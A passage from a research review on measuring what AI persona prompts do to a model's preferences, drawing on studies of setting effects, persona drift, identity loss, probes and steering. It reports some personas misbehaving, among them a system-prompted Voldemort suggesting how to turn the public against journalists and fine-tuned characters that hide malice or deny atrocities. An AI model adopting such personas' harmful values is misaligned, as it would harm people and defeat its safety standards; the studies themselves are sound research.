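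The remaining choices were between 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, such as saved lives, sums of money and extra computing power for an AI. The overall order was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Much of that order was unlikely to change, since the list included both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The order within a domain was less stable. For outcomes about human life, the two settings that disagreed most had a correlation of 0.71, averaged over the models, compared with 0.92 for world events. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

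The distances between outcomes changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues set the score of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's score by another's to get an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, a model that values saving a life twice as much as a gift of $1 million in one setting might value it nearly five times as much in another. The factor of 2.47 overstates the typical change, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if they differ only by noise. On average, exchange rates differed between two settings by a factor of 1.55.

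Ruth may affect the model's choices no more than the setting does. A character who moved one task in ten by a standard deviation would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the Assistant, as calculated earlier. Trhlik and colleagues got 0.96 by changing only what the model was writing. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different pools of options, but an experimenter should still compare Ruth with the Assistant in the same setting.

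It doesn't follow that Ruth's preferences are unreliable. Trhlik and colleagues deliberately left personas out of their experiment, and a setting that moves Ruth and the Assistant equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. In this invented example, the figures are how often each picks the contract over the poem:

| | Question alone | Reddit post | School essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 30% | 50% | 40% |
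| Ruth | 60% | 78% | 42% |

If the spread in the Thurstonian formula is 1, the gap between their scores is 0.78 for the question alone, 0.77 in the Reddit post and 0.05 in the school essay. The Reddit post makes both of them favour contracts more but barely changes the gap, while the school essay nearly removes it. An experimenter who tested only the question by itself would have overstated the effect of Ruth's description, and one who tested only the essay would have concluded that it had none. Reporting the gap for each setting avoids both mistakes.

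Asking the question alone is a convenient baseline, but there is no special reason to think it shows what a model or a character really prefers better than the other settings do. In the experiment with outcomes, the bare question was the second most unusual setting, after the Reddit post. In the experiment with countries, it moved all five models towards favouring richer countries, compared with each model's average over all the settings.

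The settings also have to suit the character. A video script makes the model speak as the presenter, which is nearly a persona in itself, so the model might drop Ruth and play a vlogger instead. Ruth could more plausibly write a note to her manager about which of two jobs she would take, or a letter to her sister about how she'd rather spend an evening.

Even then, a change between settings could reflect a change in the model's preferences or in its guess about what the user expects, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate the two. Ruth might tell her manager that she prefers contracts and her sister that she prefers poems, as many people would. She is being tactful if her choices vary with the reader in a way that raters would predict. But if her choices differ between two letters to the same sister, she probably has no stable preference. Changing the whole story is a harder test,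 and most personas in the investigation games failed it.

### Lengthening the conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay in character through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They used seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from the TV show "The Office". Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes. Others consisted of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day plan for Lyon.

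The researchers generated each 100-round conversation once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points (including the start), and asked the test questions after each cut. Holding a new conversation for every question would have taken a lot of computation. The character description stayed in the system message throughout.

The models still played their characters less well as the conversations went on. A judge model gave them lower and lower marks for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character, and the marks fell more steeply with ordinary requests than with interviews. The characters' scores on a personality test moved away from the correct values and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, the researchers also found 41% fewer of the word combinations that distinguish a character from the default. None of the conversations came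 near the limit of what the models could read, so the models still had the character's description. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript dilutes it.

Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of the real ones in WildChat, so most users would see only the beginning of the decline.

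*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) supports the idea that characters return to the default. Over 100 turns, cold personas became warmer on all three models, and sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially on the DeepSeek and GPT models. The paper compared these personas with the default persona over the same conversation, which matters because the default can change too.

*ContextEcho* (2026) documents that second kind of change, in which the Assistant itself drifts during long programming sessions. The drift was substantial in some of the 23 models studied and slight in others. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the Assistant's usual manner. An experimenter who compares Ruth after 100 rounds with a fresh Assistant may therefore mistake an effect of the conversation's length for an effect of the persona.

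Most of this evidence is about a character's manner, which may not fade at the same time as its choices. Ruth could stop sounding curt and still prefer contracts, or she could keep complaining about unreliable witnesses while making the same choices as the Assistant.

### Whether the characters stay different from each other

An older study came closer to measuring preferences. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Each character had a short conversation about a joke, a poem, chess, grammar or history, then answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The researchers took two measures from psychology.

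Rank-order stability is the degree to which a group of characters keep the same order on one value. Suppose that after a chat about chess, Ruth cares more about security than Nell does, and Nell cares more than Gus. If the order is the same after a chat about poetry, rank-order stability is high for security. The researchers correlated the characters' order between each pair of topics and averaged the results over all ten values. Ipsative stability is the degree to which a single character keeps the same order of values, such as whether Ruth puts security above pleasure after both chats.

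The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters. Studies of people have found 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, so people's rank order changed less over several years than the characters' did when the topic changed. When the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but its ipsative stability hardly changed.

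Each character kept its own order of values while the order among the characters broke down. This happens when all the characters drift towards the same profile. If Ruth, Nell and Gus all end up with nearly the same values, each gives similar answers after every chat, but the tiny differences between them are mostly noise. Kovač and colleagues checked the profiles and confirmed that the characters had converged, which they suspect is a result of training models to be assistants.

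The models in that study are old, and the researchers tested longer conversations on only one of them, with a second copy of the model playing the user. But with any model, a ranking that stays the same after every conversation may be the Assistant's rather than Ruth's, so the experimenter has to check that Ruth still differs from the Assistant and from the other characters.

Atif and colleagues' simulated survey respondents seem to contradict these findings, since few of those who expressed their values at the start drifted later. The study's design may explain the difference. Its conversations averaged about 15 turns, and no persona had to last through 100 rounds of unbroken text. Each new conversation also began with a summary of the earlier ones, including the persona's reflections on its own values, which reminded the model of those values.

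### When the description goes missing

A persona can also disappear because of a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and woke at intervals for automated checks. One day Paul's user greeted it, and it replied as if Paul were somebody else. The surrounding software sent Paul's description when a session began but not when it resumed, so the model could still read the whole conversation, in which it had been Paul, but no longer had the instruction to be him. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive checks had weakened the persona.

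In later experiments, the agent showed none of the signs of failure in 20 sessions when the software sent the description on every turn. When the software sent it only once, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, and a single automated check was enough to cause the failure. A lively conversation with a person could keep the agent in character as Paul without the description, at least for the next turn. The agent returned to character in all ten sessions that tested restoring the description.

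The failure was often hard to see, because some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. But when asked who was speaking, 17 of 18 answered as Claude or as the underlying software, while all 17 agents that still had their description answered as Paul. These results come from one model and one persona, and they concern identity rather than preferences. Even so, an experimenter who tests Ruth through an agent program should record what the program sends to the model, because she may otherwise measure the Assistant for most of a session and conclude that Ruth has no tastes of her own.

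A test of conversation length with Ruth could use the method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The experimenter generates one long conversation with Ruth and another with the Assistant, using the same requests, and cuts both after 0, 10, 50 and 100 rounds. The requests should avoid contracts, poems and the other test topics, since a character who has just written ten poems may choose differently simply because of the poems. The experimenter then presents each pair of tasks in a fresh copy of the conversation.

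The match between Ruth's shifts and her prediction key, which was 0.95 in the earlier example, provides a simple measure of what is left of her:

retention after t rounds = match after t rounds / match at the start

If the match falls to 0.38 after 50 rounds, 40% of Ruth's effect remains. The experimenter can repeat Ruth's description just before the choice. If the match recovers, the long transcript had probably weakened the description's influence. If it doesn't, the model may be imitating its own recent replies, which already sounded like the Assistant's.

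### Claiming an identity and acting on it

A model can also identify strongly with a character without much change in what it does. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 30 test items to measure identification and its effects separately. Persona-adoption depth, scored from 0 to 1, measures how fully the model identifies as the character, including when the user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far the character changes the model's answers to value-laden prompts, such as requests for harmful advice. They tested Lord Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

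On GPT-4.1, they created a Voldemort persona in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt of about two sentences, telling the model to speak in his voice and answer in character. Another put 32 biographical examples in the prompt. The other two trained the model further, and in one of those the persona was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a special tag.

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
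|---|---|---|
| Biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Training, with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Training, without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, so asking only "Who are you?" would have revealed no important difference between them. But when the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused to help, while the system-prompt version suggested turning the public against the journalists.

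Across all the models, characters and methods, deep adoption often came with little value drift, partly because of how the drift score works. Five of its six components measure harmful or misaligned answers, and the sixth measures whether the character makes excuses for knowing things it shouldn't. A model could adopt Marie Curie's character completely, including her values, and score near zero because she has no wish to hurt anyone. Ruth would also score near zero, even if she picked the contract every time.

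Safety training probably explains some of the other cases. One persona, Spiral, is a manner of speaking that GPT-4o can fall into. With this persona, the model scored 0.81 for adoption but refused all 40 harmful requests, some of them in Spiral's voice. Evidently the model could adopt a new voice and keep its usual standards.

The wording of the prompt also matters, and this is the most useful result for writing an implicit description. When Berczi and colleagues shortened the system prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort.", adoption fell only from 0.99 to 0.85, but value drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18. Four longer prompts with instructions to stay in character or answer as Voldemort would produced drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. None of the prompts listed Voldemort's values. The model had learned them from its training text, and it mostly applied them when instructed to answer in character.

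Like the short prompt, Ruth's description never tells the model to choose as the character would. It gives only her name, age, work and habits. If she has no effect, the experimenter should add a sentence such as "Answer every question as Ruth would" and test again. The sentence names no topics, so the description still only implies her preferences. The neutral characters need the same instruction, or the comparison will mix its effect with Ruth's. The evidence for adding it comes from one famous villain on one model, so it is worth trying but may not help.

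Berczi and colleagues found no case of high drift with shallow adoption, and they take this to mean that behaviour doesn't change unless the model adopts the identity. The evil persona in the study by Gilg and colleagues may be an exception, because the model chose like a villain but didn't always stay in the role.

The scores are rough. Most configurations had only eight samples for each question, which gives a rate of 50% a standard error of 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, including its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar scores as a second judge, but only for the four versions of Voldemort. Leading questions also inflated some early results. The score for Voldemort's in-character excuses fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers asked more open questions.

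Non-villainous personas can still change what a model does. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), AI agents carried out tasks that gave them chances to act riskily. Agents with personas such as "risk-averse" or "public-first" took risky actions in 17.6% of cases, compared with 21.8% for personas such as "risk-tolerant" or "self-first". Between the risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas alone, the gap was 8.75 percentage points. These descriptions explicitly name the attitude that the test measures, so the results show agents following instructions at least as much as inferring what a character would choose.

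To test Ruth's conduct, the experimenter needs a task where Ruth's values should show. One option is to ask her to summarize a recipe whose steps call for an egg missing from the ingredient list. The request doesn't mention errors, and the recipe has nothing to do with insurance. If Ruth points out the missing egg more often than the Assistant and the neutral characters do, her insistence that accounts hold up has affected her work as well as her choices. The mistake should be small enough that the Assistant mentions it only about half the time, so that Ruth has room to do better.

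### Whether preferences lead to action

The recipe test assumes that a character's preferences are related to its actions. For models without a persona, the evidence for this is mixed. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities that could receive a donation. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which of two entities a user should give money to. The advice closely matched the preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved entities they liked less.

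The advice is weaker evidence than these correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A better test is whether a model works harder for something it prefers. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, one tended in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no effect, but they tested only ten entities, so they could have missed a small effect.

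In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for tasks that left room for improvement, since extra effort wouldn't show if a model already answered as well as it could. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same experiments, reports that strong encouragement didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. It did improve essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, so the researchers used those tasks.

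They first had seven models choose between outcomes and fitted Thurstonian scores, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they told each model it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas, if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three judge models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for.

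The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make every effort against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

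The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing. The 95% range was 48.7% to 53.6%, so an effect as large as that of the word "world-class" is very unlikely. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than no prospect.

A reader of the forum post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a fair answer, although a model might write badly for a harmful sponsor because it was trained to avoid such requests, even if it doesn't believe the sponsor is real. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same test. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test people, and it isn't obvious that a person would write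 a better essay on bike lanes to save pandas than to save some other animal.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher and then carried them out. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41). But the tasks differed, so the task could account for both the rating and the result. Counting to a billion, for example, gets a low rating and is also impossible to do well. Nahum and colleagues also varied how they framed the same task. Telling a model that its effort was pointless reliably made its work worse, though this is close to telling it not to try. Offering a reward or encouragement had mixed effects.

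The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models choose consistently between tasks, and the quality of their work varies with the task and with instructions about effort. Promising them an outcome they would pick in a paired choice seems to do little to improve their work.

The "world-class" result suggests another way for a persona to affect behaviour. The word describes a writer's skill, not her preferences, and on the role-play account the model produces the essay that such a writer would write. Similarly, Ruth could read a contract more carefully because people like her do, even if the promise of a reward she likes has no effect on her. Her preferences and her careful reading would both come from the model's idea of her, but her preferences wouldn't cause the careful reading.

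Two studies compared personas' values with their actions, and both found only a weak link. Kovač and colleagues let their Tolkien characters give up to ten coins to a beggar. Characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the best model. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were worse at choosing the action that fits a value when they played a person with that value than when they were only asked to identify the action. Even in scenarios where they had identified the right action, their accuracy fell by up to 10% when they played the role.

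An experimenter could adapt the competition to test whether Ruth's preferences motivate her. Ruth would complete the same essay assignment under two promises. In one version, the sponsor pays for an archive to check its records for errors, and in the other, it pays for a poetry festival. The experimenter should first confirm that Ruth chooses the archive over the festival. The assignment must stay the same because a claims adjuster may write poor poems from lack of skill rather than lack of interest. The Assistant should write under both promises too. If the promise of the archive improves Ruth's essays but not the Assistant's, her preference has affected how well she writes. If it improves neither, her choices may still predict which tasks she picks, but they don't show that she would try harder to get what she prefers.

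Each check detects a failure that the others can miss:

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Put the same pairs into letters, notes and posts, with the Assistant in each setting as well | The preference appears only in one format |
| Repeat the choices after 10, 50 and 100 rounds | The character fades into the Assistant |
| Compare several characters after long conversations | Each character is stable, but they have all become alike |
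| Record what the software sends and ask who is speaking | The description has gone missing while the conversation still seems normal |
| Set a piece of work in which the character's values should show | The model claims the identity but works like the Assistant |
| Keep the task the same and change the promised outcome | The character's choices don't affect its effort |

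## Looking for the character's preferences inside the model

A model's choices as Ruth Dorsey don't show how it arrived at them. When it reads a request to check a contract, its activations might represent the task as a good one for Ruth. Or they might represent only that the task involves paperwork, which is associated with insurance, and the choice could follow from that association. The first would be what Gilg and colleagues call an evaluative representation, like thinking of an ice cream as good. The second would be a descriptive representation, like thinking of it as cold.

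Gilg and colleagues look for three signs of an evaluative representation. Changing it should change the model's choices. Its value for a given task should change when the character's preferences do. It should also have the same meaning for tasks that have little else in common. These tests require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run them only on open models.

### Fitting a probe to the Assistant's preferences

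The method starts from the utility scores that the experimenter has already fitted to the Assistant's choices. It has four steps:

1. Give the model one task as a user's message, without a persona and without a second option to compare it with.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the network, at the marker that ends the user's message. For Gemma-3-27B, this gives 5,376 numbers.
3. Repeat this for 5,000 tasks.
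4. Find the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts the utility scores.

If xᵢ is the list of activations for task i and μᵢ is its utility score, the last step chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (μᵢ − b − w · xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, in which the first term penalises bad predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe with more weights than tasks could reproduce all 5,000 scores exactly but fail to predict the scores of new tasks. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

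On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.867 with Gemma's utility scores and at 0.943 with those of Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers trained the probe without one topic and tested it on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe that had learned only which topics are popular, such as mathematics, would do badly on that test.

They fitted a second probe to the same scores to check how much they could predict from the text alone. This probe used a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Both models' own activations predicted the scores better than this baseline did, especially for topics left out of the training. Still, much of the Assistant's ranking seems to be predictable from subject matter. In the project's earlier report, the base version of Gemma predicted the chat version's scores on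 left-out topics at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the chat version itself, and text embeddings did almost as well as the base model.

### Reading the same probe under another character

A harder test is to put a persona prompt before each task and apply the Assistant's probe to the resulting activations without refitting it. If the probe responds only to what the Assistant likes, it should keep predicting the Assistant's scores. Its correlation with the character's scores should then be no higher than the correlation between the Assistant's and the character's rankings.

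The evil persona's ranking correlates with the Assistant's at −0.146. When a probe fitted to the Assistant was read under the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's own scores at +0.243, so the activations must have changed with the character in a way the probe detected. Gilg and colleagues tested all 42 combinations of a probe fitted to one character and read under another, using the Assistant and six personas. In every case, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the second character's scores was higher than the correlation between the two characters' rankings.

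A correlation of 0.243 is low and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's scores. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same character, the sadist Damien Kross, on a different set of tasks. Its other three characters had correlations of 0.73 (Celestine, the aesthete), 0.74 (Glenn, the pragmatist from Cedar Rapids) and 0.38 (Mortivex, the villain). Glenn is the closest of these to an implicit character, but his 0.74 would be good evidence that the probe tracks his preferences only if his ranking differed a lot from the Assistant's. If the two rankings were nearly the same, a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would also score well.

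A probe can also beat the correlation between the two rankings without containing anything about what the character likes. The invented villain from earlier differed from the Assistant only on harmful requests, and his ranking correlated with the Assistant's at −0.18. Suppose his prompt only blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations, so that the probe scores both groups alike but keeps the Assistant's order within each. The probe's predictions would then correlate with the villain's scores at 0.64.

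Something similar may have happened with the evil persona. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests at the end of the user's message, the position they used for the transfer test. The evil prompt shrank the Assistant's preference for harmless requests but did not reverse it, so the 0.243 probably doesn't come from the probe scoring harmful tasks higher. Repeating the comparison separately within harmful and harmless tasks would show where it comes from.

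A probe's predictions also depend a good deal on the character it was fitted to. Excluding the Assistant, a probe's predictions under a new character correlated at 0.43 on average with that character's scores, and at 0.674 with the scores of the character it was fitted to. Using the Assistant's probe to measure Ruth's preferences could therefore easily make them look more like the Assistant's than they are.

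### Changing one preference at a time

Blurring can't explain how a prompt raises a particular task's score. For prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for the relevant tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose them. Since half the prompts were positive and half negative, a probe could get a high correlation mostly by getting the direction of the change right. But the correlation was still 0.86 for mixed tasks, such as mathematics problems about cheese.

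The biographies that differ in one sentence give the most precise result. For each of 50 tasks, the researchers calculated how much higher the probe scored it under the fascinated version than under the bored version. The task that matched the changed sentence had the largest increase in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, where chance would give about one. In the other four, it came second, behind a similar task. On Qwen, it came first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem. Both versions mention the interest, so the probe can't be responding only to the mention of a topic.

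The probe can evidently detect one stated preference among nine other sentences. This doesn't show whether the activations would also reflect a preference that the model had to infer.

To test the evil persona on harmful requests, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 of them with harmless requests on the same subjects, added a reply that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. On Gemma, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 below harmless ones with no persona and 1.15 above them with the evil prompt. The difference on the text baseline also rose, from −3.23 to −1.01, but stayed negative. The Aura prompt shrank the difference without reversing it, so not every persona reverses it.

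This reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. On Qwen, the difference shrank at both positions but did not reverse. The text baseline is also not purely descriptive, because it too was fitted to utility scores, and it did change sign on another test, which told the model to lie and compared probe scores for true and false statements. Beating this baseline is good evidence that the model's activations add information beyond the text, but not that the text contributes nothing.

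### Steering the choice

A probe can predict choices by reading information that the model never uses to make them. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations directly would change the model's choices. They gave Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations over the words of one task, and subtracted it over the words of the other. They limited the change to 6% of the activations' typical size, because the model's writing became less coherent beyond that.

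Averaged over the six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when the researchers pushed that task down as far as they could, and about 95% when they pushed it up. The difference ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points across personas. Changing only one task's activations had roughly half the effect, and a random direction of the same size, tested without a persona, had no effect. The direction came only from the Assistant's preferences, but it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

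The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but the swing is too large for a percentage point to matter. The effect also varied by layer, and steering worked between layers 17 and 26 of Gemma's 62, although the probe predicted best at around layer 32. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three smaller models statements typical of various personalities and ideologies, and found that the activations differed most in the final third of the layers. Those models were reading statements rather than playing characters, but both results suggest that a persona may influence choices at different layers from those where it is easiest to detect.

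In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues found the choice itself at a later stage. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. At layers 28 to 34, this reversed the choice more than half the time. In a follow-up, copying all layers at once reversed the choice about 84% of the time with the same two tasks, and 31% of the time when both tasks in the second prompt were new. The copied activations therefore represented partly which task to choose and partly which position to choose. The second part is the position bias that experimenters have to average out of the choices.

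Steering along the direction can control Gemma's choices, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed the choices more. They conclude that the information behind a choice is probably spread over many directions. They also found a second direction, at right angles to the first, that predicted the preferences of various personas almost as well (a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.58).

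### Qwen and the fine-tuned sadist

The steering result did not replicate on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but at the best of the six layers tested, steering changed the choice rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Making the change up to 40 times larger didn't help. With ten pairs of tasks, this pilot could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as Gemma's. Qwen sends each word through only some of its many subnetworks, and researchers already knew that steering by adding a single direction works poorly in such models. Either the method doesn't suit Qwen, or Qwen's preference vector reflects its choices without affecting them.

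Evidence on characters created by training is mixed. For eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained to have a different character, a probe fitted to the original model predicted every character's preferences better than the original model's preference ranking did. For the version that hides malice, the original's ranking correlated at −0.14 with the character's ranking, while the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25. These figures use the best layer for each character, which favours the probe somewhat.

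The fine-tuned sadist on Qwen gave a different result. Each probe correlated well with its own character's scores (0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist) but hardly at all with the other's (−0.10 for the Assistant's probe on the sadist and +0.05 for the sadist's probe on the Assistant). So both characters had preferences that a probe could read, but each needed its own probe. If the sadist's ranking is strongly opposed to the Assistant's, −0.10 might still be higher than the correlation between the two rankings. But a correlation that close to zero makes the Assistant's probe useless for finding out what the sadist prefers.

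Training might give a model a new set of preferences, while a prompt only adjusts the existing ones. Large models might also keep their characters' preferences more separate than small ones do, as Gilg and colleagues suggest. The sadist differs from Gemma's evil persona in both respects, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right. Comparing a prompted sadist with a trained one on the same model could settle the question.

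The paper's May 2026 abstract described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". A later version claims less sharing, and the evidence supports this weaker claim. In Gemma, prompted characters share some of the Assistant's representation, but each also has a part of its own. The result for the trained sadist is close to no sharing.

### What else the probe could be reading

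The preference vector might instead represent compliance with the persona prompt. An evil character who obeys his prompt prefers harmful tasks, so a probe for obedience would appear to track his preferences. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the evil persona choose a helpful task, which goes against the prompt. Steering still worked when they moved the prompt to an earlier message, with choice rates from 10% to 90% instead of 6% to 94%. The trained Llama characters had no persona prompt to obey, and neither did the Assistant when Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe.

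These replies deal with obedience to the persona prompt fairly well, but they are less effective against a simpler explanation, that the direction means something like "this is the request to carry out". Adding that signal to a task would make any character choose it, whatever the character liked, which is what happened with all six personas. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

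A reader of the earlier report raised a related possibility, that the probe picks up what text is likely to come next. To test this, the reader suggested giving the model two statements about Abraham Lincoln, one of them false, and checking whether the same method predicts which one it selects. The reply was that the probe is applied to a single task, with no upcoming choice. That rules out a comparison between two options, but the model could still represent how likely it is to comply with a request.

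The later results on true and false statements fit the reader's explanation at least as well as the researchers'. When a user asked Gemma to say true and false statements, the probe scored the true ones higher by 1.9 standard deviations. When a prompt made the model a compulsive liar, the difference was −1.84. Gilg and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that the direction represents something good in general. But the scores could also reflect how likely the character is to say each statement, since an honest assistant is more likely to say true things and a liar is more likely to say false ones.

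An experimenter could test whether the direction represents liking or selection by asking which of the two tasks Ruth would hand to a colleague. If it represents liking, steering the contract up along the direction should make Ruth keep the contract and hand over the poem. If it represents "pick this one", she should hand over the contract. The experimenter should first ask the question without steering, to check that the model reverses its usual choices.

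### Whether the model believes what the character says

A character has beliefs as well as preferences. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing a historical figure also represents that person's mistaken beliefs as true. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if the model's activations represent the first as truer when it plays Darwin, the reason must be the character.

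The researchers studied ten historical figures and five typical people of various periods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They used a probe fitted to 1,600 ordinary true and false statements to measure how true each claim looked inside the model, with 0 set at the average false statement and 1 at the average true one. They also had the model assert a claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

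A persona prompt made the model identify as the character every time. The probe's scores for the beliefs that the character would have held fell less than its scores for matched claims that he would have rejected, so the role did leave a trace. But the mistaken beliefs stayed well short of looking true. Training had effects of very different sizes:

| Training on Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
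|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer character-training procedure | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice that makes the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because its claims are malicious falsehoods rather than old beliefs. The 0.28 comes from the two kinds that rose most, denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The values for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. It is safer to draw the broader conclusion that a model can speak fluently as a character while its activations still mark what the character says as false.

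The model often gave up a claim without leaving the role. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, Darwin admits when challenged that he is no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently about the aether. The real Darwin might have said the same, so backing down doesn't always show a lack of belief. But these characters stood by their true beliefs 65% of the time, and modesty alone wouldn't explain why they gave up the false ones much more readily.

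Like Gilg's probe, this one may measure something other than its label, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. The two measures of belief agree to some extent. The share of claims that survived a challenge rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% at one above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so neither measure can replace the other.

These results may not extend to Ruth's preferences, even though a three-sentence prompt is a weaker intervention than any training. A mistaken belief has to compete with what the model has learned, but a taste for proofs doesn't contradict any fact, so a model could represent the proof as the better task for Ruth without changing what it represents as true. The liar on Gemma shows how preferences can change without beliefs changing, since a liar needs to know which statements are false in order to prefer them.

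To adapt the challenge test, the experimenter responds to Ruth's choice of the proof with "Are you sure? Most people would rather write the poem." The experimenter should challenge the Assistant and the neutral characters in the same way when they pick the proof. If Ruth gives in as often as they do, her preference is no firmer than theirs, even if she picks the proof more often. If she gives in less often, the role affects more than her first answer.

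### The same trait in different characters

An experimenter might instead want to look for the value behind a preference, such as Ruth's insistence that things hold up. Researchers usually find a trait's direction by contrasting two sets of replies. Lu and colleagues did this for 240 traits, using prompts that encouraged or discouraged each one. They averaged the activations over each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other.

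*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, repeats the extraction under different prompted personas. It reports that a trait such as assertiveness has a different direction for each persona, and that the differences follow a consistent pattern across traits. These differences correspond to changes in how well probes work and what steering does.

This agrees with Gilg and colleagues' finding that a probe is biased towards the character it was fitted to. A direction for carefulness taken from the Assistant might therefore measure Ruth's carefulness poorly. If there is no change along that direction when the model plays Ruth, she may be no more careful than the Assistant, or the model may represent her carefulness in a way that the direction misses.

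Fitting the probe to several characters reduces the problem. Gilg and colleagues raised the average correlation on a new character from 0.49 to 0.71 by drawing the same total of 2,000 tasks from four characters instead of one. For Ruth, the training characters could be the Assistant and some of the neutral ones, so that the probe learns what preferences look like in ordinary people before it is applied to her.

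### A probe for an implied preference

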